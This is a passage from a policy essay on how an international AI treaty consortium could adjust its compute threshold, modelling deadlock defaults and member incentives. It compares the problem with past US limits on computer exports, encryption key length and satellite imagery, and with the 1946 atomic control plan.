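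The parties have used this procedure repeatedly, reaching agreement by consensus. In 2007, for example, they agreed to end most production of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, ten years earlier than planned. The possibility of a vote probably makes consensus easier, since a lone objector knows the others can go ahead. But the procedure covers only chemicals the treaty already controls. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A similar rule for AI would let members adjust a FLOP figure quickly but require new ratifications to add a new kind of limit, such as one on inference.

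It would also be slow by AI standards. The change would require six months' notice and take effect six months after that, and in that year better algorithms could make the old line three or ten times looser.

### When nobody agrees

A treaty also has to determine what happens to the line while its members argue. Suppose the line starts at 10²⁷ FLOP and the members can't agree on a change for two years. The table shows how much effective compute outside developers would have after those two years, relative to the start, if algorithms improve threefold or tenfold a year.

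| Default during a deadlock | Nominal line after two years | Threefold progress | Tenfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number frozen | 10²⁷ | 9× | 100× |
| Automatic threefold cut each year | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1× | 11× |
| Automatic tenfold cut each year | 10²⁵ | 0.09× | 1× |
| Automatic doubling each year | 4 × 10²⁷ | 36× | 400× |
| Limit expires | None | No limit | No limit |

The first row applies to the MIRI draft and to Forethought's treaty. The effective line rises over time if the number stays fixed, so a member that wants a higher line can get one by vetoing every cut, without persuading anyone.

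In a simple bargaining model, one council member wants outsiders' effective compute to stay level, and the other wants it to grow fourfold a year. Each prefers results closer to its own target, measured as a ratio. If they deadlock, the number stays frozen, and threefold annual progress makes effective compute grow threefold a year. The second member will veto any cut to the number, because a cut would take growth further below fourfold, and the first will veto any rise. The line therefore loosens threefold a year, although the first member wanted no loosening.

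If progress speeds up to tenfold a year, deadlock leaves growth too fast for both members. The second member would now accept any growth rate down to 1.6, which is as far below four as ten is above it (4 ÷ 1.6 = 10 ÷ 4). The members can therefore agree to cut growth to a rate between 1.6 and 4. Governments with vetoes may thus respond to a crisis and still let ordinary erosion continue for years.

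An automatic threefold cut moves bargaining power to the member who opposes growth. Effective compute stays level during a deadlock, so whoever wants growth has to offer something in return. This default is safer if setting the line too high is worse than setting it too low. It also benefits a consortium that wants to keep its monopoly, since members can block every increase without giving a reason.

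A tenfold cut puts more pressure on everyone to reach an agreement. If algorithms improve only threefold a year, outsiders lose 91 percent of their effective compute in two years. Their governments would have strong reasons to negotiate, but also to quit. The exit terms in the MIRI draft are meant to discourage quitting, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't keep North Korea in the nuclear nonproliferation treaty.

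Letting the limit expire favors whoever least wants a limit. Aguirre's plan starts with a threat of this kind. The United States pauses its largest training runs and warns other countries that it may resume them if they don't follow. The threat could persuade a country that fears falling further behind to join. A country that expects to win the race would ignore the threat, and carrying it out would restart the race that the pause was supposed to prevent.

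### What the deciders stand to gain

A consortium that sells access to its models earns less when outsiders can build similar ones. In Forethought's plan, members share the profits in proportion to their investment. Let L be the profit the consortium would lose from an increment, and B the benefit to outside developers and their customers. A member with a fraction e of the equity and a fraction b of the outside benefit gains money if

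b × B > e × L.

Suppose L is $100 billion and B, the outside benefit, is $150 billion. The United States, with 52 percent of the equity, gains only if at least 35 percent of the outside benefit goes to Americans. A member with 2 percent of the equity gains if its own citizens receive more than about 1.3 percent of that benefit. Small shareholders would therefore tend to favor a higher line sooner, but they don't have the votes. The American position would depend on how many outside developers were American, and many of the strongest are American at present.

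This calculation leaves out the risk of a catastrophe, which would affect everyone. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so if its government counted only its own citizens, it would ignore about 96 percent of the expected deaths. Ignoring deaths abroad gives the members a reason to raise the line too fast, and their profits give them a reason to raise it too slowly, but the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

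Companies may have even stronger interests. Forethought proposes hiring one or more existing developers to build the consortium's models. Such a contractor would understand the reserved systems better than anyone, so members would depend on it for evidence about whether the next level is safe. But each increment would let the contractor's competitors catch up. Companies without a contract would lobby their governments for a higher line. France and Germany have argued for a higher European threshold on behalf of local firms in much the same way.

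Rival states care most about their position relative to one another. A country with fewer chips benefits from a low line, because its rival can't use its extra chips for a larger training run. A country with better algorithms loses less under a compute limit, since it can do more with each FLOP. These interests can change while a treaty is in force. If China began to produce large numbers of advanced chips, it might ask for a higher line.

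Forethought's voting rules avoid most deadlocks by giving one country control, which a rival is unlikely to accept. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China equal power, which allows deadlocks. Additional voting members could break a tie, but both governments would worry about who those members were. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that either would give other countries the deciding vote, and suspects that any procedure acceptable to one would be unacceptable to the other.

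### Bargaining power and good judgment

The same essay makes a more basic criticism of the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Under the plan, governments ban a training practice everywhere once a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, agrees that it is unsafe. The essay argues that there is very little reason to expect wise decisions from this process. In the plan's scenario, governments pause at the right time and steer research in safer directions, but it isn't clear whether this is a prediction or only a hope. The plan has governments take over because competing companies have bad incentives, but it doesn't examine the incentives that the governments' own institution would create.

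One of the plan's authors replied that even loosely organized bargaining, with all research in the open, would be much better than the present situation. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the essay's other objection, that leaders won't sign. Each country would be giving its greatest rival the means to cripple its economy, and would want to know how the two would settle disputes before either used those means. The essay cites the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedure is supposed to produce different results than a contest of strength would.

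The critics are right that chips and markets don't give a government special insight into whether a model is safe. But if the procedure ignores power, a strong country that keeps losing votes could leave. The practical answer is to have experts determine how fast algorithms are improving and whether the conditions for an increase exist, and then have governments decide how much risk to accept.

This works only if the experts are free to disagree with the governments that nominated them. In China, regulators generally work inside ministries that the Communist Party leads, and officials elsewhere also come under pressure. Secret ballots would help, because a government couldn't check how its nominee had voted. The consortium could also draw each panel at random from a list that all members had approved. Under a similar rule in the MIRI draft, the country requesting an inspection of a suspected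 site and the country receiving it must both approve the inspectors.

### A possible procedure

A consortium could combine parts of these systems. The nominal line would fall each year, without a vote, by the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute would stay roughly level if members deadlocked. To raise effective compute, members would need a favorable finding from the expert panel, two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founding members. The last condition would stop a majority shareholder from acting alone.

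Emergency powers would allow cuts but not increases. A cut by the Director-General would take effect immediately and last six months unless a majority of members voted to end it sooner. This would reverse the MIRI rule, so that one government could not cancel a cut by staying silent. It would also give the Director-General a lot of power, so the treaty should limit each cut to the efficiency gain the panel can document within, say, two weeks. Members should also be able to dismiss the Director-General by majority vote. The MIRI draft seems to require consensus for this, which would let one council member protect a Director-General who favored that member.

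The Montreal Protocol's double majority could be adapted to give outside states a voice by letting them force a review. If most of them asked for an increase, the consortium would have to hold a vote within a few months and publish the panel's evidence. This would be better than requiring a majority of both consortium members and outside states for every change, which would let members block increases to protect their monopoly and outside states block cuts to protect their developers.

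The treaty could also weaken the profit motive by paying investors a fixed return. A higher line would then reduce their income only if the consortium ran short of money. Contractors would have to give the panel full access to their models but would have no say in its findings.

The automatic cut would move much of the political fight to the measurement of algorithmic progress. A government that wanted a looser line would argue that efficiency was growing threefold a year, and one that wanted a tighter line would argue for tenfold. After two years, the two lines would differ by a factor of about 11. Several laboratories in different countries could measure the rate separately, and the treaty could use the median result. With five laboratories, a government would have to influence at least three to control the number.

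## What happened when governments moved earlier technical limits

Nobody has moved a reserved line for AI, but the United States has repeatedly moved technical limits on fast computers, encryption and satellite images. In 1946, an American committee proposed giving one international body the sole right to do dangerous atomic work. The plan never took effect, but it is the closest precedent for an AI consortium.

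### Export limits on computers

During the 1990s, American companies needed a license to sell fast computers to countries that might use them to design weapons. The limit was a speed measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which exporters calculated from a machine's design. The president set the limit and the Commerce Department issued the licenses. From 1996 the main limits applied to "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

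McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, give most of the history. The rows from 1996 on are for tier 3:

| Date | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
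| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

This is a nearly thousandfold increase in about eight years, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), or roughly 2.4-fold a year. (GAO is the audit office of Congress.)

In the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002), the Commerce Department said it wanted the limit just above the speed that risky buyers could already get from suppliers outside the United States. A lower limit would have cost American companies sales without keeping fast machines from anyone. New desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limits many ordinary office machines would have needed a license for export to China.

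Because the limit followed the market, though, it was no longer tied to a fixed level of danger. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a well-known story that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, on a 958 MTOPS supercomputer. From 2002, a company could sell most buyers in China a machine almost 200 times as fast without a license. A 958 MTOPS computer was still just as useful for designing aircraft, so the rule now protected only the American lead.

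The 1996 increase quickly caused trouble. Exporters sent several computers to Russia and China without licenses, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that 17 of these shipments were illegal. Sixteen IBM machines reportedly ended up at the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb, and Russia agreed to move them only after two years of negotiations.

Congress tightened the rules in November 1997. Exporters had to tell the Commerce Department about any tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS, even to civilian buyers, who had been free to buy machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS. If another department, such as Defense or Energy, objected within ten days, the sale needed a license. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but had to send Congress a justification and then wait six months. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days.

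The waiting period delayed only part of each increase. In August 2000, the license limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, but the notice level stayed at 12,500 MTOPS until the following February.

### Justifying the increases

The law required the president's justification to cover the supply of similar computers abroad, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on American security. GAO reviewed successive justifications and found them all inadequate.

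The clearest example is the increase of 2002, when officials relied on a sales forecast and raised the limit ahead of the market it was supposed to follow. An industry coalition asked for a higher limit in August 2001. In December, the president's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early the next year. Such servers run at about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted the ten companies the report listed as makers and found that by May 2002 only Unisys was producing one, and some had no plans to. Commerce officials told GAO that they had not formally studied foreign supply because industry had made its case informally. The president's report also contained little analysis of military uses.

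The president's report left out a better argument. The State Department told GAO that limits on single machines no longer worked because buyers could link smaller ones. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had already found that people were building clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, when the limit was 28,000. But a Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters were less capable than single machines of the same rated speed, and officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said clusters were harder to run than to build.

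By then the limit was stopping very few sales. In the 2001 fiscal year the Commerce Department approved 32 computer licenses and refused one. It returned another 39 applications, mostly because the sale didn't need a license. Some exporters presumably never applied for sales they expected the department to refuse, so the figures probably understate the limit's effect.

In January 2002, inspectors had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers. Some of those computers were no longer fast enough to be covered by export controls, and Chinese authorities had refused access to the advanced ones.

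The United States also raised the limit in 2002 without the agreement of its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. State Department officials told GAO that acting alone might make later agreements harder to reach. In 1993, the United States had similarly raised the limit in its supercomputer agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500.

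### Replacing MTOPS

In 1995, a study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor measure, but the government kept using it until 2006.

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains the change. (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.) MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips performed for sound and video. This overstated the scientific ability of ordinary computers by as much as a factor of two. The new measure counted only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits and gave more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once:

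adjusted performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors.

The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. This allowed 2.5 trillion unweighted operations a second on an ordinary machine (0.75 ÷ 0.3) and about 0.83 trillion on a vector machine (0.75 ÷ 0.9).

For some minor limits, the bureau found a chip whose old rating matched the old limit, calculated its rating under the new formula and rounded up. A consortium that changed the unit of its line could do the same with a reference model. For the main limit, officials instead chose a new level, so the change of unit was also a large increase. Since the 2002 increase, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) points out that 28 of them would have needed no license under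 the new limit. GAO could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 over other figures, because they had not recorded their reasoning. The Defense Department replied that it was impractical to do the full analysis of military uses that the law required.

The new measure has lasted longer than MTOPS did. The government raised the limit in 2011, 2012 and 2016, and again in 2023, from 29 trillion to 70 trillion. It made the last increase because new 32-processor servers were about to exceed the old limit. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), Wassenaar members wanted to leave room for a few years' growth. The bureau expected no change in the number of license applications. The 1997 law still required it to report to Congress before changing the limit on "composite theoretical performance", a measure it had abandoned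 17 years earlier.

Those limits were badly suited to AI because AI chips work mostly on short numbers, which officials had stopped counting in 2006. An H100 performs less than a tenth as many 64-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. The United States therefore introduced separate controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Nvidia responded with chips for China that exchanged data just slowly enough to comply. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the technical criteria and widened the controls. The government also loosened a different limit on computing that year.

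### Encryption by key length

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In the early 1990s the United States let companies export mass-market products with 40-bit keys fairly freely but treated most products with stronger encryption as munitions, because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages.

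In December 1996 the Clinton administration raised the limit to 56 bits for exporters who committed to building or selling products with key recovery, a way for authorized officials to obtain the key (Federal Register, 1996). A consortium might offer a similar bargain, allowing larger training runs for developers who install monitoring equipment.

A 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, but by 1998 that was no longer enough to prevent a successful search. In July of that year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a key for DES, the standard 56-bit encryption method, in 56 hours. At the same speed, searching the same fraction of 40-bit keys would take about three seconds.

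Two months later the administration announced that several industries could buy encryption of any key length, with or without key recovery. The timing suggests that the DES machine influenced the decision, but companies had lobbied for years, and the Bureau of Export Administration, which then ran export controls, gave electronic commerce, law enforcement, national security and privacy as its reasons. The bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (January 2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government users abroad.

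Allies influenced the last steps. The United States eased its rules again in October 2000 to match the European Union, which was removing restrictions among its members and several other countries. The Wassenaar members then agreed to drop key-length limits on some products (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2002).

Key length remained in the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commercial Encryption Export Controls*, a mid-2000s guide for exporters, still told companies to request a review of mass-market products with keys above 64 bits. This figure had once marked a ban, but now it only triggered extra paperwork, much like the European Union's threshold for AI models.

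The bargain over key recovery failed. The administration raised the limit to 56 bits in exchange for a promise of key recovery, but within about two years it was letting important customers buy much stronger products without such a promise. An AI consortium should see the monitoring equipment working before it raises the line, because outsiders have little reason to finish the equipment once they have the higher limit.

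### Satellite images

American companies need a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to operate an imaging satellite, and these licenses long restricted the resolution of the images the companies could sell. Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a looser limit. In 2014 the government loosened the general limit from 50 centimeters to 25, after the American company DigitalGlobe argued that foreign competitors were catching up.

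A 1996 law set a separate limit for images of Israel. American companies could not sell images more detailed than those routinely available from other commercial sources. Officials set that level at two meters and did not change it to 40 centimeters until 2020, although French satellites had been offering images much sharper than two meters for years. So a limit that the law ties to the market can still lag far behind it if nobody has to check the market regularly.

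A general rule followed the same principle in 2020. The government's draft had sorted satellites into low and high risk. The Space Review describes how the final version, NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), dropped those categories and compared each satellite with its competitors instead. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2023) gives the definitions:

| Tier | Who else offers substantially the same raw data |
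|---|---|
| 1 | Sources that NOAA does not license, such as foreign companies |
| 2 | Only other American licensees |
| 3 | Nobody |

Tier 1 satellites face few restrictions because companies in other countries could supply the images anyway. The Commerce Department said the new rules would end most limits on resolution and stop the government from adding conditions after issuing a license. Officials must also consider data that companies are only planning to offer.

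Tier 3 is the difficult case, because a new ability has no market to compare it with. The rule generally allowed the government to restrict Tier 3 satellites for at most three years. In August 2023, a little over three years after the rule came out, NOAA lifted many of these restrictions, which had kept companies from offering the full abilities of their satellites (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Under this system a foreign company can loosen the American limit by launching a better camera, just as a developer could have loosened the AI Diffusion Framework by publishing a better model. The time limit also means that if officials can't agree that an ability is dangerous, companies eventually get to sell it.

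### The atomic plan of 1946

A few months after the United States used atomic bombs against Japan, the secretary of state asked a committee under Dean Acheson to plan international control of atomic energy. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the proposal. In March 1946 the State Department published it as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, a basis for discussion and not a statement of policy.

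The reasoning was much like Miotti's 77 years later. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that inspection alone cannot control a technology that rival nations are racing to develop. It therefore proposes that nations and their citizens lose the legal right to do the most dangerous work, and that an international Atomic Development Authority do it instead.

The board rejected a total monopoly. Giving an agency exclusive rights over everything atomic would disrupt so much of industry, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warns, that it might make any agreement impossible. So the board divided the field by type of activity:

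- **Dangerous:** mining uranium and thorium, making material that could fuel a bomb, and working on atomic explosives. Only the Authority could do these.
- **Safe:** using radioactive substances in medicine and research, running small research reactors, and generating power with suitable fuel. Nations and companies could do these under license, with little inspection.

The board expected the Authority to revise this division as knowledge grew. The result was a movable reserved line by type of capability.

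Classing power stations as safe depended on denaturing their fuel. The Authority would mix bomb material with another isotope, a form of the same element that makes the mixture much less explosive. Isotopes of one element are almost identical chemically, so a country that seized the fuel would need a large and difficult separation plant to turn it back into bomb material. The Authority would still own the reactors that made plutonium, even if it denatured the plutonium.

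Newspapers treated denaturing as a complete solution, and secrecy rules kept the technical facts out of the public debate. To correct this misunderstanding, the State Department (1946) released a statement in April by scientists from the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb. The scientists said denaturing alone could not make a system of control safe.

Later events bear them out. Denaturing works fairly well for uranium, and international inspectors still treat uranium with less than 20 percent of the explosive isotope as unsuitable for direct use in a bomb. But it failed for plutonium. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made from reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a large share of the isotope that was supposed to spoil it for weapons, and disclosed the test in 1977. Ordinary power reactors also make new plutonium as they burn uranium. If the plan had been in force, the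 Authority would have had to take back power stations it had already left to nations, or rely on inspection after all.

Removing an ability from an AI model, as Moonshot tried to do with hacking, carries a similar risk. A consortium that released a type of model because of such a safeguard might also have to reverse that decision after people already had copies.

Governments never tried the plan. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, with penalties for violators that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and controls afterward. The talks stalled, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

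### How the limits moved

| Limit | Did it lead or follow the market? | What happened to the unit | Tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Mostly followed; the 2002 increase relied on a forecast | New formula in 2006; separate measures for AI chips in 2022 | New notice rule in 1997; chip controls in 2022 and 2023 |
| Encryption | Followed pressure from industry and allies | Survived as a trigger for review | None in the steps from 1996 to 2002 |
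| Satellite images | Followed foreign competitors | Mostly gave way to a comparison with competitors | None in the steps from 2014 to 2023 |
| Atomic energy | Would have led, since there was no civilian industry yet | Denaturing failed for plutonium | Never in force |

In all the steps for computers, encryption and images described here, the government never made an existing figure stricter. When it wanted tighter control, it added a new procedure or a new kind of limit. The parties to the Montreal Protocol did bring deadlines forward, but they were restricting chemicals that had substitutes. An AI compute line has to keep falling just to offset better algorithms. If each cut needed a fresh vote, a consortium would be relying on a step that none of these American programs ever took, so the cuts would have to be automatic.

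Officials based their decisions to raise the limits mainly on what competitors sold, what industry wanted and what allies did, not on evidence that the next level was safe. The computer rules required a safety analysis, and GAO repeatedly found that nobody had done it properly, but the increases went ahead. Congress had required a report and a waiting period, but it could stop an increase only by passing a law. A requirement for evidence will probably have little effect on an AI line unless any increase made without that evidence is void.

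MTOPS became misleading as chips changed. Key length remained a good measure of the work needed to try every key, but governments still dropped most of the limits based on it. A better unit for AI would therefore help with measurement but wouldn't protect the line from commercial pressure.

### Where the comparisons fail

The American limits on computers and encryption applied only to exports, so companies could build whatever they liked at home. Foreign rivals could supply customers the United States refused, and this competition was the main reason the government raised the limits. Most of it would disappear if a treaty bound every country able to train advanced models. But a reserved line would also stop companies from building products for their own customers, so they would fight it harder than computer makers fought export rules.

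The computer limits also restricted speed, so a buyer could legally get more computation by running a permitted machine for longer. A limit on training compute closes that gap, but it requires someone to monitor how the machine is used after the sale.

The DES machine gave governments a reason to raise the encryption limit, because it showed that the limit was leaving banks and ordinary users exposed. If a group showed that an AI model just below the reserved line could break into hospitals, governments would want to lower the line. Officials could also calculate the number of possible keys in an encryption product before it went on sale, whereas testers can miss what a finished AI model can do.

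Mistakes about satellite images are easier to limit than mistakes about model weights on the internet. A sharp picture of a military base might help an enemy, but the damage is mostly local, and the US government can order an American operator to stop photographing a place. There are also few satellites, and everyone can see them in orbit. Once model weights are online, the damage can spread widely, and the government can't order a single operator to stop the use of copies that are numerous and hard to find.

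The atomic plan is the right model for an AI institution, but nuclear technology is easier to divide into safe and dangerous activities. Uranium mines and separation plants are large, specialized sites, and an inspector can tell them from a hospital that uses radioactive tracers. AI developers use the same chips and much of the same code for safe and dangerous models. The board also drew its line before any atomic power industry existed. An AI consortium that set its line at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to take work away from companies that already earn billions from it.
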